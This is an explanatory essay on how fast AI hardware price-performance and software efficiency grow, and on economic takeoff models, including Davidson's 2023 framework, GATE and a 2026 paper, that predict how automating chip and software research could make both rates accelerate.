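# How AI automation changes the growth of hardware and software efficiency

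## What hardware and software efficiency are, and how fast they grow

Hardware efficiency is how much arithmetic a dollar spent on chips buys, and software efficiency is how much performance developers get out of that arithmetic. Together, they describe how much AI a given budget can buy. Today's AI systems are neural networks, programs that do arithmetic on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers through training, in which a computer works through a huge body of text, images and practice problems and adjusts the numbers a little at a time. The finished system, or model, does more arithmetic each time someone uses it.

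Hardware and software efficiency have both risen steeply since the early 2010s. For most of that time, people did nearly all the research behind the rise, but AI systems now do a growing share of it. Economists and AI researchers have built models to predict how this will change the two growth rates, and their predictions differ widely.

### The quantities and how they fit together

A FLOP (short for floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP per dollar, or hardware price-performance, is how much computation a dollar spent on chips buys. It equals a chip's speed multiplied by its time in service, divided by its price. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and cost around $30,000 in 2023. At that speed, two years of service comes to roughly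 2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. The actual figure is lower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, chips usually run at 20% to 70% of their peak speed in training.

Software efficiency is how much effective compute one physical FLOP yields, given the algorithms, data and training methods in use. Researchers usually measure it backwards, as Epoch AI does in describing its index of model capabilities: better software lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. If last year's methods needed 6 × 10^24 FLOP for some level of performance and this year's need 10^24, software efficiency has risen sixfold. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency, measured against the methods of a fixed year. So:

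effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × software efficiency

The three terms multiply, so their growth rates add when measured in doublings (or logarithms) rather than percentages. Suppose that in one year spending doubles, FLOP per dollar rises 1.5-fold and software efficiency rises sixfold. Effective compute then grows 2 × 1.5 × 6 = 18-fold. That is about 4.2 doublings, with 1 from spending, 0.6 from hardware and 2.6 from software. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, also observed that hardware and algorithmic gains multiply, and argued that a good model of AI progress needs measures of both.

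Training a model and running it (inference) have separate costs, and a method can cut one while raising the other, which complicates all the numbers below. For example, a developer can train a small model for much longer than would be cheapest, so that each later answer costs less. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, perform better for a given amount of training but cost more to run. "Software efficiency" on its own usually means training efficiency, while the prices customers see reflect the cost of inference.

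### How fast FLOP per dollar rises

The most recent hardware estimate, from Epoch AI, weights chips by what buyers spent on them. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch divides the total peak performance of all the AI chips sold by the inflation-adjusted dollars paid for them. The data cover 24 chips, including some from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. In the fitted trend, performance per dollar grows 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At 49% a year, it doubles every 1.7 years.

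Growth was very uneven over the period behind that trend. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over from the H100. Twelve quarters with one big change of generation are weak evidence for a growth rate, and price-performance would have looked nearly stagnant if the series had stopped in mid-2024. The prices also aren't fully comparable, because Nvidia's include its profit margin, while Google's and Amazon's are closer to what those companies pay for the chips.

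Longer data series mostly show lower growth rates. They cover graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. All the rows below come from Epoch AI, and the annual rates for the older series are calculated from their doubling times.

| Chips | Years | What counts as performance | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | Operations × bits per number | 1.7 years | 49% |
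| 470 GPUs of all kinds | 2006–2021 | 32-bit operations | 2.46 years | 33% |
| The 26 of those common in AI research | 2006–2021 | 32-bit operations | 2.07 years | 40% |
| The best-value GPU of each month | 2006–2021 | 32-bit operations | 2.95 years | 26% |
| 33 AI chips | 2010–2023 | 32-bit operations | 2.1 years | 39% |

The older rows count operations on 32-bit numbers, and AI work has largely moved away from those. Neural networks work well enough with less precise arithmetic, so chip designers added support for 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, along with tensor cores, circuits that only multiply grids of numbers. According to Epoch AI, the H100 is about 15 times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 32-bit numbers, and about 30 times as fast with 8-bit numbers. A 32-bit series leaves out these gains. The spending-weighted series multiplies operations by the number of bits in each, so it counts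 both speed-ups as about 7.5-fold. This includes the gain from specialised circuits but excludes the gain from shortening the numbers. An AI developer whose methods work with shorter numbers therefore gains more than 49% a year, and the extra gain can be counted as either hardware or software progress.

The measured growth rate also depends on how chips are weighted. The study of 470 GPUs counts a gaming card that no AI laboratory bought as much as a best-seller. A spending-weighted figure, on the other hand, rises whenever buyers switch to better chips that already existed. Epoch AI suspected a similar effect in its older data, where part of the faster growth among AI researchers' GPUs might come from laboratories spending more on top GPUs, not from faster progress in the chips themselves.

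The apparent speed-up in hardware progress seems to come mostly from a change in how progress is measured. In the spending-weighted study, Epoch AI also compares Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 with its P100 of 2016 and finds the newer chip about 37 times more cost-effective. Over nine years, that is again close to 49% a year. Two chips are too few to establish a trend, but the match suggests that price-performance in the operations AI uses had been rising at this pace for some time. The older figures for AI chips don't clearly conflict with this pace, since the 95% interval around their 2.07-year doubling time runs from 1.54 to 3.13 years.

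Some recent work still uses the lower rate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, assumes that hardware price-performance improves about 1.3-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold.

### How fast software efficiency rises

Early studies measured the least computation needed to train a network to do a fixed task. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 a developer could match the image-recognition accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark 2012 network, with 44 times less computation. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, growing about 1.7-fold a year. Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for chip progress, would have given only an 11-fold gain over the same period.

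A single task soon becomes too easy to be informative, and so do most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale. It fits a statistical model to 1,324 scores by 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, giving each AI model one capability number and each benchmark one difficulty number. The expected score depends on the gap between the two. Because some benchmarks have scores for both older and newer models, the scale covers a longer period than any single benchmark could.

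To separate software from compute, they then assumed that

C = k × log(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute in FLOP, k says how much capability extra compute buys, and b stands for the quality of the methods. Estimating k takes models that share one recipe and differ in size. Ho and colleagues had enough data for three such families, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year.

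The central estimate is sixfold, but the uncertainty ranges from no improvement to 50-fold. Much of this uncertainty comes from k. The estimate is fivefold using the slope from the original LLaMA family, fourfold using LLaMA 2, and 20-fold using LLaMA 3.1. A small k raises the estimate because it means that extra compute does little for capability, so more of the observed improvement is attributed to software, and each unit of that improvement also converts into a larger saving of compute. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. The yearly rise in b is also uncertain. Even with the LLaMA 2 slope taken as given, the 95% interval runs from no improvement to tenfold.

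If one follows the models with the best methods (the highest b) instead of the most capable ones, the same data imply about ninefold growth a year, with a range from 3-fold to 40-fold.

Besides noisy data, estimates disagree because some improvements are worth more at large scale than at small. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in one of 10^25 FLOP. A real example is the Transformer, the network design that replaced an older one called the LSTM in 2017 and 2018. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a huge improvement to the Transformer and notes that its advantage grows with scale. Another large improvement was the "Chinchilla" correction of 2022, which fixed a mistake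 in how developers had been scaling up their training runs. Because of such scale-dependent improvements, small experiments will show less progress than comparisons of each year's largest models. The equation of Ho and colleagues assumes the same rate of progress at every scale, and they say they lack the data to test this.

If part of the measured gain came only from bigger training runs, software efficiency would have grown more slowly on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson agrees this weakens the case for progress through software alone, but he guesses AI companies measure their progress every few months, which would keep the distortion small.

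Estimates also differ in how they measure performance. Many researchers use pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this number does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Estimates based on loss therefore leave out the gains from reinforcement learning. Benchmark scores include them, but a reasoning model scores higher partly because it computes more while answering, and an equation that includes only training FLOP counts the whole improvement as better software. This matters for the sixfold figure because every model that pushed the frontier in Ho and colleagues' data after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

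Sixfold a year is a reasonable estimate of growth in training efficiency, though threefold or tenfold would fit the evidence almost as well. Even at threefold, software efficiency has grown much faster than hardware efficiency. At sixfold, software efficiency doubles about four and a half times for each doubling of FLOP per dollar.

### The cost of running a model: a worked example

The price of using AI has fallen faster than either rate. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the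 same score for 0.04 cents a question.

If chips deliver 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, hardware accounts for about a sixth of the 13-fold improvement, measured in doublings (0.6 out of 3.7). Everything else accounts for the remaining factor of 13 / 1.5, or roughly nine.

"Everything else" includes better algorithms, smaller models and pricing. A small model that matches last year's large one is a real gain in software, but its developer may have used extra training compute to achieve it, for instance by having a large model teach the small one. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached performance level falls 75-fold a year at first and only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest one reason is that companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up. The same division by 1.5 leaves about 50-fold a year for a new performance level and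 about threefold for an old one. A company that sells below cost to win customers also lowers the price without any change in efficiency.

The 1.5 figure is doubtful here because the speed of running a large model often depends more on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory than on how fast it calculates. Epoch AI found that over the 2010s memory bandwidth doubled only about every four years, while computing speed doubled every 2.3 years. Lately bandwidth seems to have grown faster than computing speed. A November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* is that the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If each FLOP of new hardware really does about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier, and costs what the price-performance trend implies, then hardware accounts for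 about 2.7-fold of the 13 and the remainder shrinks to about fivefold. This is a rough calculation from one year of data, but it shows that the split depends heavily on how hardware progress is measured.

The 13-fold figure is also open to dispute. The price of solving mathematics problems fell 16 to 19-fold a year, and that of solving game puzzles fell 7 to 10-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a yearly fall of 5 to 10-fold for a fixed level of benchmark performance, and an earlier analysis by Epoch AI found falls of 9 to 900-fold, depending on the milestone. The remainder of ninefold does not confirm Ho and colleagues' sixfold, although the two are close, because ninefold concerns the price of answers and sixfold concerns the computation used in training.

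### The research equation

All of these are rates from a period in which people did most of the research. To say what happens when AI does more of it, one needs a rule that connects research to growth. Nearly all the models in this field start from a version of one equation:

growth rate of efficiency = c × (research effort)^λ × (efficiency)^(−β)

Efficiency here is either FLOP per dollar or software efficiency, and each field has its own equation with its own values. The constant c only sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up as research effort grows. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the speed, because they get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures diminishing returns, or how much harder each advance makes the next one to find.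 If β and λ are both 1, a field that has doubled its efficiency needs twice the effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

Now let research effort grow steadily at a rate n. For efficiency to grow steadily too, at some rate g, the right-hand side of the equation has to stay constant. Its effort term grows at λ × n and its efficiency term shrinks at β × g. They cancel when λ × n = β × g, which gives

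g = (λ / β) × n = r × n

The returns to research, r = λ/β, are the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If effort grows at a constant rate n, efficiency growth settles at r × n. Growth above that rate slows down because the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than effort does. If effort doubles every two years, efficiency doubles every 16 months when r = 1.5 and every four years when r = 0.5. Researchers estimate r by comparing a field's past efficiency gains with the past growth of its research effort.

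As long as people supply the effort, nothing special happens at r = 1. Effort grows as fast as companies hire, and r merely scales the result. It becomes a threshold once AI does the research, because efficiency then feeds back into effort. Take the simplest case, in which AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of chips. When running a model takes half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Effort is then proportional to efficiency, and the equation turns into

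growth rate of efficiency = c × (efficiency)^(λ − β)

If r is above 1, λ exceeds β, so the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as efficiency rises. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2 and each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and infinitely many doublings would take a total of about 41 months. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and efficiency in the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. A real technology would hit a limit first. With λ = 1 and β = 2, r is 0.5 and each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so a 12-month doubling is followed by doublings of 24 and 48 months. If r is exactly 1, growth is steady and every doubling takes the same time.

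The same loop exists for chips, but a better chip design adds no research effort until someone has manufactured the chip and started using it.

### Partial automation and scarce inputs

The automated share, f, is the fraction of tasks in a field of research or production that AI performs, so full automation means f = 1. The effect of a given f on output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one research input can replace another. It equals the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that a producer uses when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a lack of the other, but if σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output.

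Imagine research made up of many equally important tasks, where AI takes over a share f and does them as fast as anyone could wish, while the human researchers all move to the tasks that remain. For σ below 1, the largest possible speed-up is

(1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0, where every task is needed in fixed proportion, automating 90% of the tasks speeds research up at most tenfold, however good the AI is. The limit rises to 100-fold at σ = 0.5, and there is no limit at σ = 1 or above.

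Computing power can run short as well as human labour. Software researchers need it to test their ideas, and more AI labour does not create more of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In a formula of this form, σ is always 1. With compute held fixed, ten times the labour gives about 3.5 times the progress, and a hundred times the labour gives about 12.6 times. If σ is 0.5 and the weights stay the same, ten times the labour gives only about twice the progress, and no amount of labour can give more than about 2.2 times. Limits set by the computing power available for experiments are called compute bottlenecks.

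## The view that automation speeds up both together

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) presented the first detailed model in which AI gradually takes over both hardware and software research, with a separate equation and automated share for each. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how long it would take to get from AI that can do 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that can do all of it, so he had to forecast FLOP per dollar and software efficiency together. In his median forecast, they speed up almost in step. Each doubles about every three years a decade before full automation, and every few months by one year before it.

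### One time step

The Full Takeoff Model is a simulation that repeats one calculation. Each repetition starts with the effective compute of the world's largest training run at that point in the simulation, measured relative to 2020 methods.

The size of the training run determines which tasks AI can do. Davidson's best guess is that 10^32 effective FLOP is enough for 20% of cognitive tasks and 10^36 is enough for all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. He had little evidence for this 10,000-fold gap. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or a factor of roughly 100,000. The relation between brain size and IQ in humans suggested a factor closer to 100. He considered any factor between 10 and 100 million plausible.

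A task counts as automated only when there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. This condition rarely matters in the simulations, because chips that can train a model to do the task can also run a vast number of copies of that model.

In the research step, AI does the automated tasks in each field and people spread themselves over the rest. Their combined input goes into that field's version of the research equation, which gives the new FLOP per dollar or the new software efficiency. Spending on training runs also rises, partly because automation makes the whole economy grow faster. Multiplying FLOP per dollar, software efficiency and spending gives the effective compute of the next training run. That run produces AI that can do more tasks, and the calculation starts again.

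An improvement in either hardware or software efficiency raises research input in both. It makes the next training run bigger, so AI can do more kinds of task, and it lets companies run more copies of AI on the tasks it already does.

Davidson set the growth rates of human research effort by hand. At first, real spending rises about 4% a year in hardware research and 20% in software research. Once AI can do about 6% of tasks, people recognize its value and the rates rise to 17% and 25%. The share of the world's chips used for the largest training run also rises steeply until it reaches a cap.

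### What a given automated share adds

Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in a field. The people who used to do them move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human effort. If AI works through its own half at the same doubled pace, the field as a whole does twice as much research. In general, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies research input by at least

1 / (1 − x)

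AI can usually do better than keep pace, because companies can run far more copies than there were human researchers. With unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, the multiplier reaches the upper limit given in the previous section, which can also be written as

1 / (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is related to the elasticity of substitution, σ, by σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Davidson's best guess is ρ = −0.5, so σ is two-thirds and the exponent is 3. Automating half the tasks then multiplies research input by 2 to 8. Automating 20% of tasks multiplies it by 1.25 to about 2, and automating 75% multiplies it by 4 to 64.

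The upper limits depend heavily on ρ, which he based on economic evidence that he considered only weakly relevant. At ρ = −1.25, for example, automating half the tasks would raise research input at most 3.5-fold.

These multipliers apply to the research done in a year. The lasting effect on growth is smaller, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Davidson's expectations were close to the bottom of the ranges. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guessed that by the time AI could do 20% of tasks in the wider economy, it would have automated 20% to 40% of AI research and made that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. At 40% automation, the formulas give a multiplier of 1.7 to 4.6.

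### How the two fields differ in the model

Hardware research has much higher returns than software research. Doubling cumulative spending on hardware research doubles FLOP per dollar about five times, while doubling cumulative spending on software research doubles software efficiency only 1.25 times. The full *Takeoff speeds report* gets these numbers by dividing past growth in efficiency by past growth in research spending. Davidson halved the software figure from 2.5 because the data came from image recognition, where researchers get quick feedback, and he expected slower progress on something nobody had built before. In both fields, the returns shrink towards zero as efficiency approaches a physical limit.

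Each field also needs something that AI labour can't supply. Hardware researchers must test materials and chip designs with physical equipment, so the model reserves a fixed share of hardware research tasks for equipment. If unlimited AI did all the cognitive work and nobody added equipment, hardware research would go about 100 times as fast, a figure Davidson called a wild guess. Software research is limited by the computing power available for experiments. That supply grows as chips improve, so hardware progress loosens the limit on software.

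Hardware improvements also take effect more slowly, because chips of a new design are at first a small part of the total, while better software can run immediately on every chip already installed. The model tracks existing chips and each year's production separately, and users can add a delay between a new design and the start of production.

With these values, either field could keep accelerating by itself once AI did all its cognitive work. Software, with returns of 1.25, only narrowly passes the threshold of 1. In hardware, physical equipment does 30% of the tasks, which cuts the effective returns to 0.7 × 5.2, or about 3.6. That is well above 1, but according to the report, chip manufacturing time will probably slow the loop down.

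### The results

Davidson ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain parameters at random from ranges he had chosen. These are the median doubling times in the years before AI could do all cognitive tasks:

| Years before full automation | FLOP per dollar doubles every | Software efficiency doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years |
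| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years |

FLOP per dollar goes from growing 25% a year to tenfold a year, and software efficiency from 27% a year to about 30-fold. Most of the change comes in the last two years. Software seems to be growing faster at the end, but the table rounds doubling times to a tenth of a year, so the true values in the last row could be almost equal or differ by more than a factor of two. Each number is also a separate median, so the table doesn't describe any single run.

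The median time from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them is 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of runs take between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Automation makes this period about 2.5 times shorter than it would be with human effort alone. When Davidson varied one parameter at a time, the ones that mattered most were the compute needed for full automation, the gap between 20% and 100%, the penalty for parallel research and the returns to software research. The returns to hardware research are not among the seven parameters he lists.

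The *Takeoff speeds report* uses a rough calculation to show how doubling times could become so short. It assumes that 20,000 people now need two years to double software efficiency, which is 40,000 years of work, and that a doubling will take 100 times as much work, or 4 million years, by the time AI can do all the research. A developer that trained this AI with 10^32 effective FLOP over four months could then use a tenth of the same computing power to run 100 million AI researchers. They would do 4 million years of work in about two weeks, though the report gives roughly a month. The calculation leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments, which is the main reason to doubt it.

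### Why the two rates stay close together

Since hardware research has about four times the returns of software research, one might expect FLOP per dollar to pull ahead. The equations suggest why it doesn't. Efficiency grows r times as fast as cumulative research, and the growth rate of cumulative research is simply this year's research divided by all past research:

growth rate of efficiency = r × (this year's research / all past research)

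Chip research is an old field, in which a year's work adds only 4% or 5% to the total. Taking 4.5% and multiplying by 5.2 gives growth of about 23% a year. AI software research is young, and a year's work adds about 20%. Multiplied by 1.25, that gives 25%. (With continuous compounding, both rates mean a doubling roughly every three years.)

Suppose automation triples this year's research in both fields. In hardware, the year's addition rises from 4.5% to 13.5% and growth rises to 70%. In software, the addition rises from 20% to 60% and growth rises to 75%. Both growth rates triple, even though the returns are very different.

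Diminishing returns to research matter more over time. A year of tripled effort adds much more to the total of past software research than to that of past hardware research, so the boost to software fades sooner. But the boost to hardware is smaller from the start because hardware research needs physical equipment. Each effect limits the boost to one of the two, which helps keep their growth rates close.

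A similar cancellation occurs in the report's estimate of when AI starts to contribute more than growth in human research. If effective compute doubles or triples every year (the report uses a continuously compounded rate of 100%), AI adds 100% × f to the yearly growth of software research input, where f is the automated share of tasks. In hardware it adds only 70% × f, because 30% of tasks need equipment. Human input after the "wake-up" grows 25% a year in software and 17% in hardware. AI's contribution therefore overtakes human growth when f passes 25/100 in software and 17/70 in hardware, about a quarter in both cases. According to the report, bottlenecks would raise these shares somewhat.

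Some of the similarity also comes from the model's assumptions. The model has a separate automated share for each field, but it uses the same setting in both for how much easier research is to automate than the rest of the economy. The shares therefore rise together unless there is too little computing power to replace the people in one field. This setting couldn't represent AI becoming good at writing training code long before it could design chips. The matching starting rates also depend on the value chosen for software returns. If Davidson had kept it at 2.5, software efficiency would have started out doubling every 1.4 years, about twice as fast as FLOP per dollar.

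### Problems with the model's structure

Users of the model choose how much compute full automation needs and how much less is enough for 20% of tasks. A formula sets all the other thresholds by stretching or squeezing one curve. Oddly, if the 20% threshold stays fixed, raising the requirement for the hardest tasks lowers it for the easiest ones. For example, if the hardest tasks need 10^39 effective FLOP instead of 10^36, while the threshold for 20% stays at 10^32, the threshold for automating 5% of tasks falls by a factor of about 12, and the jump in investment comes about two and a half years earlier.

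Linking the two ends of the curve has some justification, since whatever spreads out the hard tasks might also spread out the easy ones. But if the hard tasks are hard because they need, say, a different kind of training, there is no reason for the easy ones to change. This flaw affects the model's dates more than its comparison of hardware with software, because both fields use the same curve.

Conclusions drawn from changing one parameter at a time have a related problem. In the model, widening the gap between 20% and 100% automation, with the difficulty of full automation fixed, brings full automation sooner because early AI systems have longer to help with research. In reality, whatever widens the gap could also make the remaining human tasks a tighter bottleneck. With a gap of 10^7, a ρ of −1.25 and no option to compensate for less training with more thinking time, full automation comes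 later instead. Davidson's 10,000 runs include correlations between some parameters, so the medians in the table are less exposed to this problem than the one-at-a-time results.

The assumption that the list of tasks is fixed is harder to defend. Automation may create new research tasks that AI is bad at, so AI could do all the old tasks without fully automating research. The *Takeoff speeds report* represents this indirectly, by making the remaining tasks more important as AI does more of the automated ones. A more negative ρ strengthens this effect. This approach is workable while people still do much of the research, but much less so for the last row of the table, where doublings take only a few months because AI does nearly everything.

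The model also ignores delays in putting AI to work, assumes that people move instantly to the tasks that remain, and leaves out training data. Davidson used his judgment to adjust for such limitations. He lengthened his forecasts by about 30% overall, but also raised the probability of a transition in under a year, in case AI's abilities improve suddenly.

### What GATE changed

Epoch AI programmed the Full Takeoff Model and later published its own model, *GATE* (2025), which differs most in how it sets investment. Davidson had acknowledged that his rules for spending before and after the "wake-up" were crude. In GATE, an imaginary planner decides how much the world saves and how to divide those savings among chips, other equipment, and hardware and software research. The planner tries to maximize people's consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption. Automation raises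 economic output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research, so both kinds of efficiency rise further.

GATE also includes adjustment costs, which make it more expensive to expand the stock of chips or other equipment quickly than slowly. Hardware efficiency has a limit that users can set, and energy supply can also hold back growth.

GATE also offers two extreme cases for the people whose work AI takes over. In one, they all move to the remaining tasks, and in the other, they all stop working. In Davidson's formula, automating half of the tasks would multiply research input by between 1 and 4 if the researchers who did those tasks left, instead of between 2 and 8.

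The planner is an improvement on a jump at an arbitrary 6%, but the basic version goes too far by giving it perfect foresight, which lets it invest for automation that is still years away. Real investors disagree about what AI will be able to do, and a company doesn't collect all the benefits of its research. *GATE* has optional settings that account for these two problems, and they tend to reduce investment. Like the 2023 model, *GATE* has a fixed set of tasks, leaves out data, and treats software progress as a single number that is the same at every scale. It better explains why investors would fund both kinds of research, but it offers no new evidence that AI will automate them at the same pace.

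### Which of the 2023 inputs are out of date

Davidson's model started from a world where AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the largest training run of mid-2022 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and notes that a buyer could not have found $100 billion of AI chips at the time. Companies now spend well over that on AI chips each year, so much of the jump in investment that the model placed in the future has already happened. The median date for full automation, 2043, was based on those old inputs. Even in 2023 it was very sensitive to them, moving to 2034 when Davidson lowered the median compute requirement from about 10^36 to about 10^31 FLOP.

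Of Davidson's inputs, the growth of software efficiency is the furthest from current estimates. He assumed that efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, or grew about 1.3-fold a year, whereas Ho and colleagues estimate sixfold a year. Over the six years from 2020 to 2026, his rate gives a fivefold improvement and theirs gives about 47,000-fold. The difference is a factor of roughly 9,000, which is nearly the whole gap in compute that he assumed between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. Even at a more cautious threefold a year, software efficiency would have improved about 140 times more than he assumed. He defined his compute thresholds using 2020 methods, so faster software progress means AI would reach all of them sooner.

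Hardware efficiency has also improved faster than the model's starting rate, though by a much smaller margin. In Epoch AI's spending-weighted series, FLOP per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, compared with every three years at the model's starting rate. Part of that difference comes from how the series counts operations.

The two rates are therefore no longer close. The 2023 model's idea that automation multiplies both by a similar factor could still hold. If AI tripled the research done in each field tomorrow, the doubling time for FLOP per dollar would fall from 1.7 years to about seven months, and the one for software efficiency from four and a half months to six or seven weeks. But AI would have to add as much to chip research as to software research.

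## The view that automating chip research has the largest effect

Extra research effort speeds up progress in chips and software about equally at first, but its lasting effect depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates in which ideas get harder to find much more slowly in chips than in software. In the paper's model, automating 1% of chip research does as much to set off hyperbolic growth as automating 5% of AI software research. If AI did the same share of tasks everywhere in the economy, hyperbolic growth would start once that share passed 13%.

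Tom Davidson, who built the 2023 model, wrote the paper with Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. Their model is much simpler. Users set the automated share in each field directly, without simulating training runs, and in the basic version those shares stay fixed. As a result, users can work out with algebra whether growth will keep speeding up.

### How the parts of the model connect

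The model contains software efficiency, FLOP per dollar, economic output and a general level of technology that stands for everything else research improves. AI labour connects them. It is the number of AI workers that the world's chips can run:

AI labour = spending on chips × FLOP per dollar × software efficiency

Fixed fractions of these workers go to software research, chip research, general research and ordinary production. This creates two feedback loops. In the technological loop, AI researchers improve chips and software, so the same spending runs more AI researchers. In the economic loop, AI workers raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips.

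AI and people combine in each field according to

research effort = (human labour)^(1 − f) × (AI labour)^f

where f is the automated share. Each doubling of AI labour therefore multiplies research effort by 2^f, an increase of 7% if AI does a tenth of the tasks and 41% if it does half. The formula sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, to 1, which rules out a bottleneck from human labour. If σ is lower, the effect of extra AI labour fades, though Davidson and colleagues show that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

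### Chips and software with everything else fixed

The simplest version leaves out the wider economy. Let S be software efficiency and H be FLOP per dollar, and suppose that spending on chips and the number of human researchers stay constant. AI labour is then proportional to S × H. With no penalty for parallel work (λ = 1), the research equations from the first section become

growth rate of S = c_S × (S × H)^(f_S) × S^(−β_S)

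growth rate of H = c_H × (S × H)^(f_H) × H^(−β_H)

Collecting the powers of S and H gives

growth rate of S = c_S × S^(−(β_S − f_S)) × H^(f_S)

growth rate of H = c_H × H^(−(β_H − f_H)) × S^(f_H)

Automation has changed each field in two ways. It has reduced diminishing returns from β to β − f, because each advance now provides part of the extra effort that the next one needs. It has also added a cross-effect, in which better chips speed up software research by running more AI software researchers, and better software speeds up chip research in the same way.

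Davidson and colleagues put β at about 1 for software and 0.2 for chips. Automating a tenth of the tasks in each field reduces β for software from 1 to 0.9, which hardly matters, but halves β for chips from 0.2 to 0.1.

Whether growth keeps speeding up depends on whether the cross-effects can overcome the diminishing returns that remain. Write g_S and g_H for the two growth rates. Software growth speeds up when

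f_S × g_H > (β_S − f_S) × g_S

and chip growth speeds up when

f_H × g_S > (β_H − f_H) × g_H

If neither field can accelerate alone, the first condition needs g_H to be large enough relative to g_S, and the second needs it not to be too large. Some ratio of the growth rates satisfies both only if

(β_S − f_S) × (β_H − f_H) < f_S × f_H

Multiplying out the left side produces a term f_S × f_H that cancels the one on the right. Dividing what remains by β_S × β_H gives

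f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H > 1

This last form also covers the cases where one field can accelerate by itself. Since r = 1/β when λ = 1, it is the same as r_S f_S + r_H f_H > 1.

Counting doublings gives the same result. If AI labour doubles once, research effort in chips rises by f_H doublings, which eventually yields r_H × f_H doublings of FLOP per dollar. Software efficiency gains r_S × f_S doublings. Both gains add to AI labour, so the original doubling leads to r_S × f_S + r_H × f_H further doublings. If that sum is 0.5, the next rounds add 0.25, then 0.125, and the total, including the original doubling, approaches two doublings. If the sum is above 1, each round is larger than the one before.

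### Why one automated task in chip research counts for five in software

With r_S = 1 and r_H = 5, automating another percentage point of software research adds 0.01 to the sum, while automating another percentage point of chip research adds 0.05. Chip research adds more because each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles FLOP per dollar five times but software efficiency only once, and a doubling of either doubles AI labour. The effort needed to sustain the same percentage growth therefore doubles after a 32-fold rise in FLOP per dollar, but after only a twofold rise in software efficiency.

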